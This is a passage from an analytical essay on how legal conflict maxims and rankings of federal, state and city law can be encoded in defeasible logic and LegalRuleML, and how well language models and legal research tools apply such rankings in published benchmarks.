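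Prakken and Sartor (1997), in *Argument-based Extended Logic Programming with Defeasible Priorities*, built the same idea into a model of legal debate. Brewka notes that their handling of preferences drew on his unpublished ideas. A proof in their system is a dialogue in which a proponent makes an argument and an opponent attacks it. The argument succeeds if the proponent can leave the opponent without a reply, whatever the opponent tries. Either side can also argue about the priorities, so if one side argues that its rule should prevail because it is more specific, the other can reply that the competing rule ranks higher.

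Governatori and colleagues give an example of such a dispute. Charlie, an immigrant in Italy with an Italian parent, applies to join the army under a 1992 law. The army rejects him under Article 51 of the constitution. Both sides agree on the facts, which norms apply and what those norms mean. The army argues that the constitution prevails as *lex superior*. Charlie's lawyer replies that the 1992 law prevails as *lex specialis* because it deals specifically with foreigners who enlist to gain citizenship. The lawyer would lose on the usual view that *lex superior* takes priority over *lex specialis*, but that priority is the only point in dispute.

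They also studied when a change to the ranking alone can reverse a conclusion. In general this problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. This hardly matters for a question with two or three conflicting rules, because a program can try every ranking.

Disputes between American states and their cities call for rankings of this kind. In California and Nebraska, the order of a state statute and a city charter depends on the subject. An encoder could write:

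- statewide ⇒ (state > charter)
- municipal ⇒ (charter > state)

In Vista's case, the second rule would apply and the city would win. In Lincoln's case, the court has not yet decided which condition holds, so the program would have neither condition among its facts and would leave the conflict unresolved. A fixed ranking of state law over city law would give the wrong answer in Vista's case and would decide Lincoln's before the court has.

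### LegalRuleML

Researchers who encode laws need a common format if others are to check and reuse the result. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) supplies one. OASIS is a consortium that publishes open technical standards, and LegalRuleML is a markup language, a way of writing rules in a text file with labels that a program can read. The ranking in the bag example would take one line:

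`<lrml:Override over="#state" under="#city-ban"/>`

An encoder can attach other information to a rule:

- its source, down to a single sentence or word of the legal text
- its jurisdiction, meaning the area or subject over which an authority has power
- the authority that created, endorsed or enforces it
- the dates on which it came into force, took effect and applied
- its strength, meaning whether it is strict, defeasible or a defeater

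One rule can have several sources, so the savings rule in the bag example could point to both the ordinance and the state act. Amounts can change over time. In an OASIS example, statutory damages rose from $500 in 2000 to $750 in 2006 and $1,000 in 2010, and a program should pick the figure for the date of the offense. A rule's status can also change, so an encoder could mark Lincoln's wage ordinance as suspended while the injunction lasts.

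LegalRuleML can also record rival readings of a provision as alternatives and tie a reading to a particular jurisdiction or period. The format does not specify how the alternatives arose or which one is right.

The specification discusses the maxims but does not apply them. It cites Prakken and Sartor's point that a more specific local regulation might not override a more general constitutional norm. It also mentions Antoniou's proposal for rules whose conclusions are rankings, like the pair above for California and Nebraska. But the specification's override element applies only to two particular rules, and it has no element for ranking one authority above another. A program applying *lex superior* across a whole body of law would have to read each rule's authority and generate the overrides itself.

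A LegalRuleML file needs another program to reason over it before it can produce answers. Lam and Hashmi wrote a translation from LegalRuleML into a version of defeasible logic that also handles obligations and permissions, and added it to SPINdle, an open-source reasoning program. The translation turns factual statements into facts and overrides into entries in the superiority relation. Definitions become strict rules and rules about conduct become defeasible ones, unless the encoder specifies otherwise.

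They illustrate the translation with a sales contract that puts a 5 percent surcharge on special orders but exempts premium customers:

- r1: special order ⇒ obligation to pay the surcharge
- r2: special order, premium customer ⇒ obligation not to charge it
- r2 > r1

They also ran the software on a telecommunications consumer code from 2016, encoded as 6 definitions and 78 rules about conduct. They measured only time and memory, so the test doesn't show whether the encoded rules captured the consumer code's meaning.

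Making definitions strict by default is reasonable for a contract, which usually defines a term once, but risky for layered law. Suppose a national law and a city regulation define "food stall" differently, as in the Chinese example of a definition conflict, and a business meets one definition but not the other. If both definitions were strict, the program would prove both that the business is a food stall and that it is not. An override could not fix this, because a strict proof bypasses the ranking. The encoder would have to mark both definitions as defeasible.

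### From the encoded rules to a reference answer

Computing the answer takes little computation time. Lam and Hashmi cite a 2001 result that a program can find all the conclusions of a defeasible theory in time proportional to the theory's size. The paper with the platypus example describes a program that in 2000 could already answer queries over hundreds of thousands of rules.

The proof gives an evaluator the reasons for an answer as well as the answer itself, because each line depends on particular facts, rules and rankings. If a model gives the right answer for the bags but explains that the newer law prevails, the evaluator can see from the proof that the model used the wrong principle. The evaluator can also change one fact or ranking and rerun the program to answer a new version of the question. Some benchmarks produce their reference answers this way.

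The result depends on the encoding, and some relations between layers do not fit a ranking. Even where a ranking fits, someone has to read the law correctly before the program runs. For example, if the encoder writes that Lincoln employers must pay adults at least $15.26 in 2027 under state law and at least $15.55 under city law, neither requirement negates the other, so the rules do not conflict. The program derives both obligations, and the employer has to pay at least $15.55 even though state law ranks above city law.

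Another encoder might read the state's wage act as also permitting employers to pay $15.26 and no more. That permission contradicts what the city's rule implies, so the two rules now conflict. The state's rule prevails because it ranks higher, and the program concludes that the employer may pay $15.26, which follows correctly from this encoding just as the earlier result followed from the first.

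The LegalRuleML specification distinguishes these readings as weak and strong permission. Conduct is weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if a rule expressly allows it, as a "U-turn permitted" sign does at a traffic light where U-turns are normally banned. Nebraska's provision that an employer "may pay" the youth wage looks like a strong permission. The attorney general left open whether the act gives a similar permission for adults. An encoder could record both readings as alternatives, and the program would return $15.55 under one and $15.26 under the other.

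## What a ranking of authorities leaves out

The recipe for *lex superior* assumes that two rules have opposite conclusions and that every rule of one government outranks every rule of another. Much of layered law does not meet either assumption.

### Wage floors that apply together

Suppose an encoder writes the three wage laws for an adult café worker in Lincoln, Nebraska, in 2027 as "the minimum wage is $7.25", "the minimum wage is $15.26" and "the minimum wage is $15.55", and adds that there can be only one minimum wage. The rules now conflict, and a program that ranks federal over state over city law returns $7.25. The encoder created that conflict by treating each figure as the complete answer. What the laws require is a payment of at least each figure:

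- federal: covered employer ⇒ pay at least 7.25
- state: works in Nebraska ⇒ pay at least 15.26
- city: works in Lincoln, ordinance in effect ⇒ pay at least 15.55

These duties do not conflict, so the ranking has nothing to decide and the employer owes the highest figure:

legal minimum = the highest of the federal, state and city figures that apply and are in effect

Economists treat the highest of the federal, state and local minimum wages as the legal minimum. *From Workplace to Residence* (2022), a study of minimum wages and housing markets, applied this rule to each ZIP code to simulate a rise in the federal minimum from $7.25 to $9 in January 2020. The legal minimum rose in 5,741 ZIP codes, 84.6 percent of those in the calculation. In the rest, a state or local law already required at least $9, so the change in federal law, the highest-ranking of the three, had no effect.

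An evaluator could ask a model the same kind of question about Lincoln. If Congress raised the federal minimum wage to $15.40, the café's minimum would stay at $15.55 with the ordinance in effect and rise from $15.26 to $15.40 with the ordinance blocked. A model that applies the highest-ranking law would answer $15.40 in both cases.

The formula works only between laws that cover the same employer. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) compares norms by the courses of events that violate them. The city's duty is stricter by that test for an employer subject to both laws, because any wage that breaches Nebraska's floor also breaches Lincoln's. But the ordinance covers fewer employers, only those in the city with at least four employees. Neither law is therefore stricter overall, and a program has to compare them employer by employer. Cutting the café's staff from ten to three in the question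 would show whether a model does this.

### Laws about who may legislate

The same encoding fails in Birmingham, Alabama. The program would have a federal duty to pay at least $7.25, a city duty to pay at least $10.10, and a state act that sets no wage. Ranking the state above the city would therefore change nothing, and the program would return $10.10 instead of the correct $7.25.

The *Alabama Uniform Minimum Wage and Right-to-Work Act* (2016) bars cities from enacting or administering ordinances that make private employers provide a wage or benefit that state and federal law do not require. It voids such ordinances and bars anyone from inferring a city's power over wages and benefits from its home rule status. A city ordinance requiring private employers to provide paid leave would therefore be void even if it contradicted no state leave rule.

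An encoder can repair the program by making it derive whether the ordinance is valid before it applies the wage rule:

- enact: the council passed the ordinance ⇒ valid
- act: the ordinance sets private employers' wages ⇒ ¬valid
- act > enact
- city: valid, works in Birmingham ⇒ pay at least 10.10

The rules "enact" and "act" have opposite conclusions, so the ranking now matters. The program derives that the ordinance is invalid, so the rule "city" does not apply and only the federal floor remains. The act also exempts ordinances that deal specifically with a city's own employees. An evaluator could ask about a $10.10 minimum for Birmingham's shop workers and then about the same minimum for its city hall staff. A model that had learned only that Alabama cities cannot set wages would get the second question wrong.

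A ranking of authorities also has to be adjusted to handle field preemption. Arizona's registration provision punished people for failing to do what federal law already required, so someone encoding the laws by listing each one's duties would find two rules with the same conclusion. But the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Arizona v. United States* (2012) that in an occupied field "even complementary state regulation is impermissible".

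*Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (2022) defines a link between rules, called "despite", that could express this. The subordinate rule becomes invalid as soon as the dominating rule's conditions hold, whether or not the two rules reach opposite conclusions. But the subordinate rule stays invalid even if something else invalidates the dominating rule, which fits preemption badly. If a court struck down the federal registration scheme, Arizona would have a good argument for enforcing its own provision again.

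Another part of the Arizona statute made it a crime for noncitizens without work authorization to seek or do paid work. Congress had imposed criminal penalties on employers but only civil ones on the workers. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the missing criminal penalty as a deliberate choice and held that the state crime obstructed that choice. Someone encoding the law would have to write a federal rule against such a penalty, although no sentence in the federal statute states that rule.

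The Court also struck down a provision on arrests without a warrant. But it refused to block a requirement that police check some people's immigration status, because state courts had not yet interpreted it. A fixed ranking of federal over state law cannot explain why the Court struck down three provisions but not the fourth. Asking a model about each provision separately would show whether it uses any test besides that ranking.

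### Void rules and outweighed rules

The Alabama case depends on the distinction between a rule that is invalid and one that a stronger rule outweighs. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen described law as a hierarchy. In de Martim's summary, each norm derives its validity from a higher one, up to a fundamental norm that lawyers have to presuppose. On this view, Birmingham's ordinance was law because the state had given the council power to make it. The ordinance lost its validity because the legislature withdrew that power, not because a rule about the right level of wages outweighed it.

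An outweighed rule remains law and governs other cases. In Brewka's ship example, the filing requirement in the federal Ship Mortgage Act outweighs the state code's rule that possession is enough to protect a creditor's claim. The code still protects a creditor who takes possession of a tractor. If Congress repealed the Act, the code's rule would cover ships too, without a new vote in any state.

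Repeal would raise a harder question in Alabama. The 2016 act is still in the 2025 Code of Alabama, as Justia's *Alabama Uniform Minimum Wage and Right to Work Act* (2025) shows, and a bill to repeal it died in committee, according to LegiScan's *AL HB291* (2025). If the act only outweighed Birmingham's ordinance, repeal would return the city's minimum to $10.10 at once. But the act made existing ordinances "null and void", which suggests that the council would have to vote again. A court might have to settle the point, so a good reference answer would give the reasons on both sides. The question is still useful because today's minimum is $7.25 whether the ordinance is void or outweighed, so a model's answer about the current minimum can't show which interpretation it reflects.

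Kelsen's order of validity traces which rule authorizes another, which is different from ranking whose rule prevails. Federal law can displace a Nebraska statute, but the legislature's power to pass that statute comes from the state's constitution, not from Congress. An encoder has to record both relations.

### Institutions that govern institutions

Computer scientists have built models in which one set of rules governs another. King, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions*, arranged rules in tiers. The first tier tells people what to do, and the second tells the makers of the first tier which duties they may impose. In their example, a contract for photographs of storm damage obliges a person to report their location before leaving an area. The person's own policy forbids the contract to impose that duty in a sensitive place. In simplified form,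 the policy's rule has a duty inside a prohibition:

prohibited(obliged(report location, before leaving), until leaving)

Their program follows a sequence of events and records a violation whenever the contract imposes the forbidden duty. The violation does not cancel the duty. The contract's designers can remove the term, replace it, or keep it and accept the consequence, which in this example is that the person refuses the contract.

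If an encoder treated Alabama's "shall not enact" this way, a council that set a local minimum wage would be breaking the law, but employers would still owe the wage. The model fits cases where a lower government can be punished for a law that remains in effect, but it does not by itself represent a clause that makes the law void.

King's doctoral thesis, *Governing Governance* (2016), distinguishes two kinds of higher rules. Some govern how a legislator should design a law, and a legislator who breaches them may face a fine or see a court annul the law. Others govern whether the legislator can change the law at all. King writes these as "counts-as" rules, under which a majority vote, for example, counts as changing the law only if certain conditions hold. The US Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws, so a vote in Congress cannot make last year's lawful conduct a crime. In *When Do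 Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, King, Dignum and Jonker point out that checking validity is difficult because each change can alter the conditions for later changes.

A test could separate the two constraints by asking whether the council broke the law and whether employers must pay more. In Birmingham the answer to both is no, because the council voted before the state act existed and the act then voided the ordinance. If another Alabama city passed the same ordinance today, its council would violate the act, but employers still wouldn't have to pay more. A model that inferred one answer from the other would get one of the two cities wrong.

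### Subjects that belong to the lower layer

Kelsen's picture also helps explain why Vista could ignore California's prevailing wage law. A charter city gets its power over municipal affairs directly from the state constitution, as the legislature gets its own power, so the legislature is not the city's superior on those affairs. The Supreme Court described a similar relation in the Arizona case, writing that the national and state governments both "have elements of sovereignty the other is bound to respect".

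A ranking that depends on the subject gives the right result in Vista's case. The city's rule took precedence over the state's prevailing wage law without making it void, so the state law still applied to cities without charters. An evaluator can test this by changing one fact at a time. Vista wins as a charter city paying for a fire station, but it would lose if it had no charter, or if the dispute were about paying its own staff less than the state minimum wage. A model with a fixed ranking would give the same answer in all three cases.

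Sometimes the higher law deliberately leaves a point to the lower one. The European Union's small claims procedure is uniform across countries, but national law can determine which court hears a claim. Finland sends all such claims to the Helsinki District Court (Linna and Linna, 2025, *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*). Someone in Finland who asks where to file needs the national rule, even though EU law ranks higher and governs the procedure. A test can include a question like this to see whether the model consults the lower law when the higher law alone does not give the answer.

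### The army applicant

The difficulties so far concern what a ranking can express. Lawyers can also disagree about which maxim should supply the ranking, as in the dispute over Charlie, the immigrant who wants to join the Italian army. The two rules in that dispute might look like this:

- constitution: foreigner ⇒ ¬join
- statute: foreigner, Italian parent, seeks citizenship ⇒ join

Charlie meets the conditions of both rules, so the ranking alone determines the result.

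| Maxim applied | Ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Lex superior* | constitution > statute | Charlie may not join |
| *Lex specialis* | statute > constitution | Charlie may join |
| Neither | none | Unresolved |
| Both at once | circular | The logic does not allow it |

Governatori and colleagues advise checking whether a different ranking would change the outcome before looking for a legal argument to support that ranking. In Charlie's case it would. But if Charlie were also over the army's age limit, and no rule outranked that limit, Charlie would lose under either maxim and the argument about the constitution would be pointless. An evaluator can test a model's understanding of the dispute by adding the age limit to the facts and checking whether the model's answer points this out.

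*Lex superior* usually takes priority, so Charlie's lawyer might do better to argue that the statute and the constitution don't conflict. The second paragraph of the real Article 51 lets a statute treat "Italians not belonging to the Republic" as citizens for admission to public office. If those words covered Charlie and the army, the constitution itself would permit the exception, so the statute would not have to outrank it.

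Linna and Linna likewise treat *lex specialis* as a way to find the rule made for the situation, rather than to resolve contradictions. They also note that a special law often leaves parts of the general law in force, so a program that selects one whole statute over the other may discard provisions that still apply.

To test whether a model uses rank or specificity, an evaluator could move the ban on foreigners from the constitution to an ordinary statute without changing its wording. The ban would then have the same rank as the 1992 law. If the ban were also no newer than that law, the 1992 law would prevail because it is more specific, and Charlie could join.

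### Precedents ranked by court, then by date

Court decisions can conflict too, and lawyers in common law countries have a settled way of combining rank with date. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, formalize it so that a program could check the predictions of legal AI systems:

decision p beats decision q if p comes from a higher court, or if both come from the same court and p is later

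The comparison applies only to decisions that still bind the court. The main example is a new case before the High Court of England and Wales, with six relevant earlier decisions.

| Decision, oldest first | Court | Winner | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supreme Court | Plaintiff | Overruled by decision 3 |
| 2 | A lower court that binds the High Court | Plaintiff | Binding |
| 3 | Supreme Court | Defendant | Binding |
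| 4 | A lower court that binds the High Court | Plaintiff | Loses its force because it went against decision 3 |
| 5 | County court | Defendant | Never binding |
| 6 | County court | Plaintiff | Never binding |

Only decisions 2 and 3 remain, and decision 3 prevails because it comes from the higher court. The defendant should therefore win, although four of the six decisions, including the latest, favored the plaintiff. A model that went with the majority of precedents or followed the newest one would get the case wrong.

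This example does not show whether a model gives a court's rank priority over a decision's date, because decision 3 is also later than decision 2. A better test would include a later lower-court decision that is still binding. That can happen when the Supreme Court's ruling did not apply to the lower court's case but both rulings apply to the new one.

Sometimes the precedents give no single answer. Di Florio and colleagues treat decisions made on the same day or even in the same week as simultaneous, because a court making one could not have taken the other into account. If two such decisions from the same court conflict, their formula returns both outcomes. A test should then accept "the precedents do not settle this" as the right answer.

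American courts can't be ranked in a single order either. A state's highest court has the final word on what the state's statutes mean, and the US Supreme Court has the final word on federal law. The Nebraska Supreme Court's reading of the state wage act would therefore prevail over a federal appeals court's, even if the federal court's came later. Di Florio and colleagues acknowledge that a court's binding authority can depend on context, but leave this to future work. An evaluator could give a model conflicting readings from the Nebraska Supreme Court and the federal appeals court, first of the state act and then of the federal one.

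### Conflict policies that the user can choose

Some programs let the user choose the maxim. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020), a master's dissertation, describes a program that draws each norm as a point and each conflict as a line between two points. The program colors the points so that no line joins two of the same color, which means that norms of the same color don't conflict. It then compares these groups to find the most important norms. Importance depends on the policy, which can be *lex superior*, *lex posterior* or *lex specialis*.

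Joyce's most advanced version also allows "curtailment", in which one norm limits another without eliminating it. In one example, an employee must keep work information confidential but must also share information about a joint project with a partner company. Curtailment could limit the duty of confidentiality to information outside the project. The Omaha ruling, which blocked the city's minimum wage only for young workers, had a similar effect.

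Joyce's method does not mark a permission and an obligation as conflicting, because a permission can generally override an obligation. This makes sense for an employee's right to request a day off, but it would cause trouble in layered law. Nebraska's permission to pay a 15-year-old $13.50 would override Lincoln's duty to pay $15.55 whichever maxim was chosen, and a city's permission to pay less would override a state's duty to pay more. Whoever encodes the rules would have to mark such pairs as conflicts for the maxim to have any effect.

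With that correction, the 15-year-old's wage would depend on the policy. *Lex superior* gives $13.50, while *lex posterior* gives $15.55, because the ordinance is newer than the state's youth wage. *Lex specialis* gives no answer, because the ordinance covers a smaller area and the youth wage covers a narrower group of workers, so neither rule is more specific. An evaluator could put these rules in an invented country, specify whether its courts prefer the higher rule or the later one, then ask again with only that preference changed. A model that answered $13.50 both times would be ranking the state above the city regardless of the stated preference.

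## How well models apply a ranking of authorities

In a benchmark built from artificial rules, the question gives the ranking of authorities and the model only has to apply it. When two rules conflict in real law, a model usually has to work out the ranking too. A model could be good at applying a ranking but bad at working one out, so a good score on artificial rules is weak evidence that it can resolve conflicts in real law.

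### Legal research tools and the order of courts

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three commercial research tools that use retrieval in the spring of 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search databases of statutes and cases, while Ask Practical Law AI searches articles by lawyers at Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's parent company. The researchers registered their 202 questions publicly before the test, so they could not select the ones the tools got wrong. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on a third of the questions, and each of the other two on just over a sixth.

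Some of these answers got the ranking of courts wrong. Westlaw's tool answered that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a 2013 US Supreme Court decision on a federal statute. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska court had not cited *Millbrook* in the case that supposedly reversed it. Anyone who knew how American courts are ranked could have rejected this answer without looking up either case.

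Other errors were harder to catch. In one answer, Lexis+ AI reported that the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit had not settled what an employee must prove in a certain kind of retaliation claim. It cited that court's own decision in *Lapham v. Walgreen* on one side and two trial court decisions, from 2019 and 2020, on the other. *Lapham* prevails because it is later and comes from the higher court, but the tool gave it no more weight than the trial court decisions.

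In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri statute against sleeping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck the statute down.

Magesh and colleagues trace such errors partly to what a legal search returns. Researchers who study retrieval in general often assume that every document in the collection is true and applies to the question. A legal database also holds overruled decisions and outdated rules, so someone has to work out which documents still bind. A court that abolishes a rule has to describe it, so a search for the rule can return the decision that ended it. Lexis+ AI once stated a California rule on searching cars and cited the decision that had overturned it.

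The researchers also estimated that an authority that did not apply contributed to 38 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 34 percent of Practical Law's and 23 percent of Westlaw's. Multiplying these shares by each tool's hallucination rate gives roughly 6 to 8 percent of all questions for every tool. Mistakes about rank were rarer still, because the category also includes law from the wrong place and the wrong statute. Westlaw's additional errors came mainly from misreading sources it had found. For example, it reported that an appeals court had found a federal provision unconstitutional, when the court had rejected a defendant's argument that it was.

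Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw's database flagged as bad law. If so, readers saw the overruled rule without the citation that could have alerted them to the problem.

One answer that the researchers marked wrong later became right. Practical Law's tool answered that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit. This was wrong when the researchers collected the answer in March or April 2024, because the appeals court for that circuit had held in 2023 that the federal ban on their possessing guns was unconstitutional. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024.

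These rates describe products that are more than two years old. In 2026, Afane and colleagues tested later AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, but they measured whether the tools could find state statutes, so their results do not show whether mistakes about the order of authority have become less common.

### Recognizing an overruled precedent

A court overrules an earlier decision when it declares that courts should no longer follow it. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether models recognize when one case overrules another, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. The pairs come from a list in the *Constitution Annotated*, a reference work on the US Constitution, which includes a case only if a majority of the Court explicitly overruled it.

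The researchers gave five models the full text of each overruling opinion, with a median length of about 17,600 words, and asked three questions. In *Hohn v. United States* (1998), for example, the Court overruled *House v. Mayo* (1945). The questions for this pair were:

1. Which case did *Hohn* overrule?
2. Did *Hohn* overrule *House*? (The right answer is "true".)
3. Did *House* overrule *Hohn*? (The right answer is "false".)

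For the second and third questions, the models could also answer "unknown". The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the true relation | Reject the reversed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8 | 11.9 | 91.9 |

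On the first question, models were often marked wrong for naming only one case when the Court had overruled several. They also named cases that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule, and occasionally cases it did not mention. When asked what the Court had overruled in a 1914 decision, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case from 1925.

GPT-5 was less accurate on older cases. It named the overruled case for 82 percent of the 154 pairs in which the overruling decision dates from 1954 or later, 54 percent of the 65 pairs from 1882 to 1953, and only 6 of the 17 earlier pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a case's era affects all the models' performance because they were trained mostly on modern legal texts. The evidence for this is much weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 75, 72 and 65 percent in the same periods. Its drop from 72 to 65 percent amounts to about one case among the 17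 earliest pairs. Lawyers and journalists also write a great deal about recent overrulings, so GPT-5 may have done better on recent pairs partly because it had learned some of the answers in training, before it was given the opinions.

In every pair, the later case overruled the earlier one, so a model could get full marks on the second and third questions by comparing dates. Including pairs in which the later case cites the earlier one without overruling it would have prevented this.

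The models evidently did not take it, since most did badly on the second question. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131 pairs and confirmed the relation for only 100, although it had named the overruled case in 173. So for at least 73 pairs, it failed to confirm a fact it had produced from the same text. That looks more like reluctance to commit than a failure to understand the opinion. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly answered "false" 55 times, which is the more dangerous error for a lawyer who wants to know whether a case is still good law.

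The scores near zero probably don't reflect comprehension alone, because the opinions usually state plainly what they overrule. The long inputs or the required output format may also have lowered the scores.

The study tests only part of what layered law requires of a model. Both decisions in a pair come from the same court, so the later one prevails and rank plays no role. A model could do well on all three questions and still answer incorrectly when asked whether a state court can reverse the US Supreme Court.

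### Early benchmarks with artificial rules

Researchers can remove the need for legal knowledge by inventing the rules. Kazemi and colleagues did this in 2023 with BoardgameQA, which presents contradictory information and states a preference for deciding which to believe. In 2024 Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou built a benchmark directly from the reasoning patterns of defeasible logic.

Early studies of this kind found that models handled conflicting information poorly, but the BoardgameQA benchmark is now close to solved. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 92.8 percent on it for Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with only four billion parameters. If a model of that size still ranks a city's ordinance wrongly, the reason is probably not a general inability to apply a stated preference.

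### DERELAB: a reliable expert and a less reliable one

Both of those benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, whereas *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses a program to generate new ones. Each is a conversation that introduces facts one at a time, and after each fact the model has to determine whether a hypothesis still holds. The objects have made-up names such as "Kitylu", so a model cannot answer from memory.

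In some conversations the facts come from two experts, and the model learns at the start that Expert A is more reliable than Expert B. In a simplified item, the model might have to decide whether the Kitylu is blue, given that it is made of titanium and that things made of titanium are generally blue. The experts then disagree about its color, and the program varies who speaks first.

| Order of statements | Right answer after the first | Right answer after the second |
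|---|---|---|
| B denies that it is blue, then A affirms it | No | Yes |
| A affirms that it is blue, then B denies it | Yes | Yes |

A model that always followed the most recent source would get the second row wrong, because it would apply *lex posterior* (the later rule prevails) where the question requires *lex superior* (the higher authority's rule prevails).

In another version, Expert B reports that one link in a chain of rules does not hold. Expert A does not dispute this but supplies a different rule that bypasses that link. The model is also instructed that the more reliable expert's statement overrides the other's only if the two contradict each other, much as minimum wage floors can coexist.

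Sadhu and colleagues give no separate score for the items with two experts, but combine them with items about exceptions and irrelevant facts. The next table covers conversations of all these types. It includes only the turns on which the model had just answered "yes", and gives the percentage of right answers after a new fact supported the hypothesis and after one defeated it.

| Model | After a supporting fact | After a defeating fact |
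|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 95.4 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, with extended reasoning | 88.1 | 87.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 95.0 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 97.8 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 |

If a user asks a chatbot about Lincoln's wage ordinance and then mentions the injunction, the user has given it a defeating fact. Based on these numbers, GPT-5.1 would hardly ever change its answer in response.

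Sadhu and colleagues call the gap between the two columns confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. The data don't quite establish that, because a model that simply tended to answer "yes" would produce the same gap. The researchers left out the turns needed to rule this out, those in which the model had answered "no" and a new fact then supported the hypothesis.

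GPT-5-mini's results fit their explanation especially badly. In other conversations, about properties that members inherit from their category, it answered correctly after 99.7 percent of defeating facts, so it has no general difficulty revising its answers. Even in the conversations in the table, it correctly labeled 95 percent of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis. When asked whether the information "supports" the hypothesis, it may have answered whether any support remained.

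Qwen3-32B's score after a defeating fact rose from 30.7 to 87.3 percent when the researchers let it use extended reasoning before answering. The instructions otherwise allowed only a one-word reply. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 percent, but it had to answer without extended reasoning, so its score is a poor guide to how well it could do if it worked through the conflict first.

### ArgGYM: four ways to use the same preferences

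ArgGYM reports the effect of preferences more directly. Its 1,440 problems use ASPIC+, a formal system that builds arguments from premises and rules and uses stated preferences to decide which argument defeats which. A program computes the right answers, and Deveci and colleagues checked them against a second, separately written program, which agreed on the status of every claim.

The problems fall into twelve tasks. In the task closest to a question about precedence, the model reads a set of rules and labels each claim as justified, overruled or undecided. One item includes these lines, rewritten here in the notation of defeasible logic:

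- ko9 ⇒ ls2
- gn5 ⇒ ¬ls2
- ls2 ⇒ ik2
- mk7 ⇒ lq8
- lq8 ⇒ dv8
- ¬mk7 > mk7

The claim mk7 is overruled because the last line gives priority to its opposite. The claim dv8 depends on mk7 through lq8, so it is overruled too. Two rules reach opposite conclusions about ls2, and the item ranks neither above the other, so ls2 is undecided, as is ik2, which depends on it.

A ranking of authorities is harder to apply when an argument has several steps. Suppose an invented country ranks federal law over state law and state law over city law. A city rule classifies delivery riders as employees, and a federal rule gives employees sick pay. Together they imply that riders get sick pay, but a state rule says riders get none. The federal rule outranks the state rule and the city rule does not, so the result depends on which of them is compared with the state rule.

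Under the *last-link* principle, only the final rule of each argument counts. The federal rule outranks the state rule, so riders get sick pay. Under the *weakest-link* principle, every rule in each argument can count, and ASPIC+ has two ways to compare the two sets of rules. In the *elitist* comparison, an argument is weaker if one of its rules ranks below every rule of the other. The city rule ranks below the state rule, so the argument for sick pay loses. In the *democratic* comparison, an argument is weaker if each of its rules ranks below some rule of the other. The state rule ranks below the federal rule, so the argument against sick pay loses.

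| Principle | Comparison | Do riders get sick pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Last-link | Either | Yes |
| Weakest-link | Elitist | No |
| Weakest-link | Democratic | Yes |

The superiority relation in defeasible logic gives the last-link answer here because it compares only the two rules whose conclusions conflict. A judge would probably first ask whether the federal statute lets a city decide who counts as an employee, which none of these comparisons can determine.

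Each ArgGYM problem states which principle and comparison to use whenever they can affect the answer. The next table shows, for nine of the eighteen models, the percentage of problems each model solved completely at its best reasoning setting. The last column covers only the task of labeling claims.

| Model | All problems | Last-link | Weakest-link | Labeling claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4 | 92.9 | 71.8 | 61.7 |
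| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 70.8 | 55.0 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0 | 50.7 | 39.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3 | 50.1 | 28.5 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 39.2 | 51.1 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.5 | 44.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.3 | 37.4 | 17.2 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 22.4 | 31.1 | 13.6 | 20.8 |

Gemini models have improved quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about a third of the problems, while Gemini 3.8 Flash solved more than four fifths. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-5 at naming overruled cases. The two studies' tasks are very different, but the improvement is a reason to expect that current models would also do better with overruled cases than the models of 2025 did. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models.

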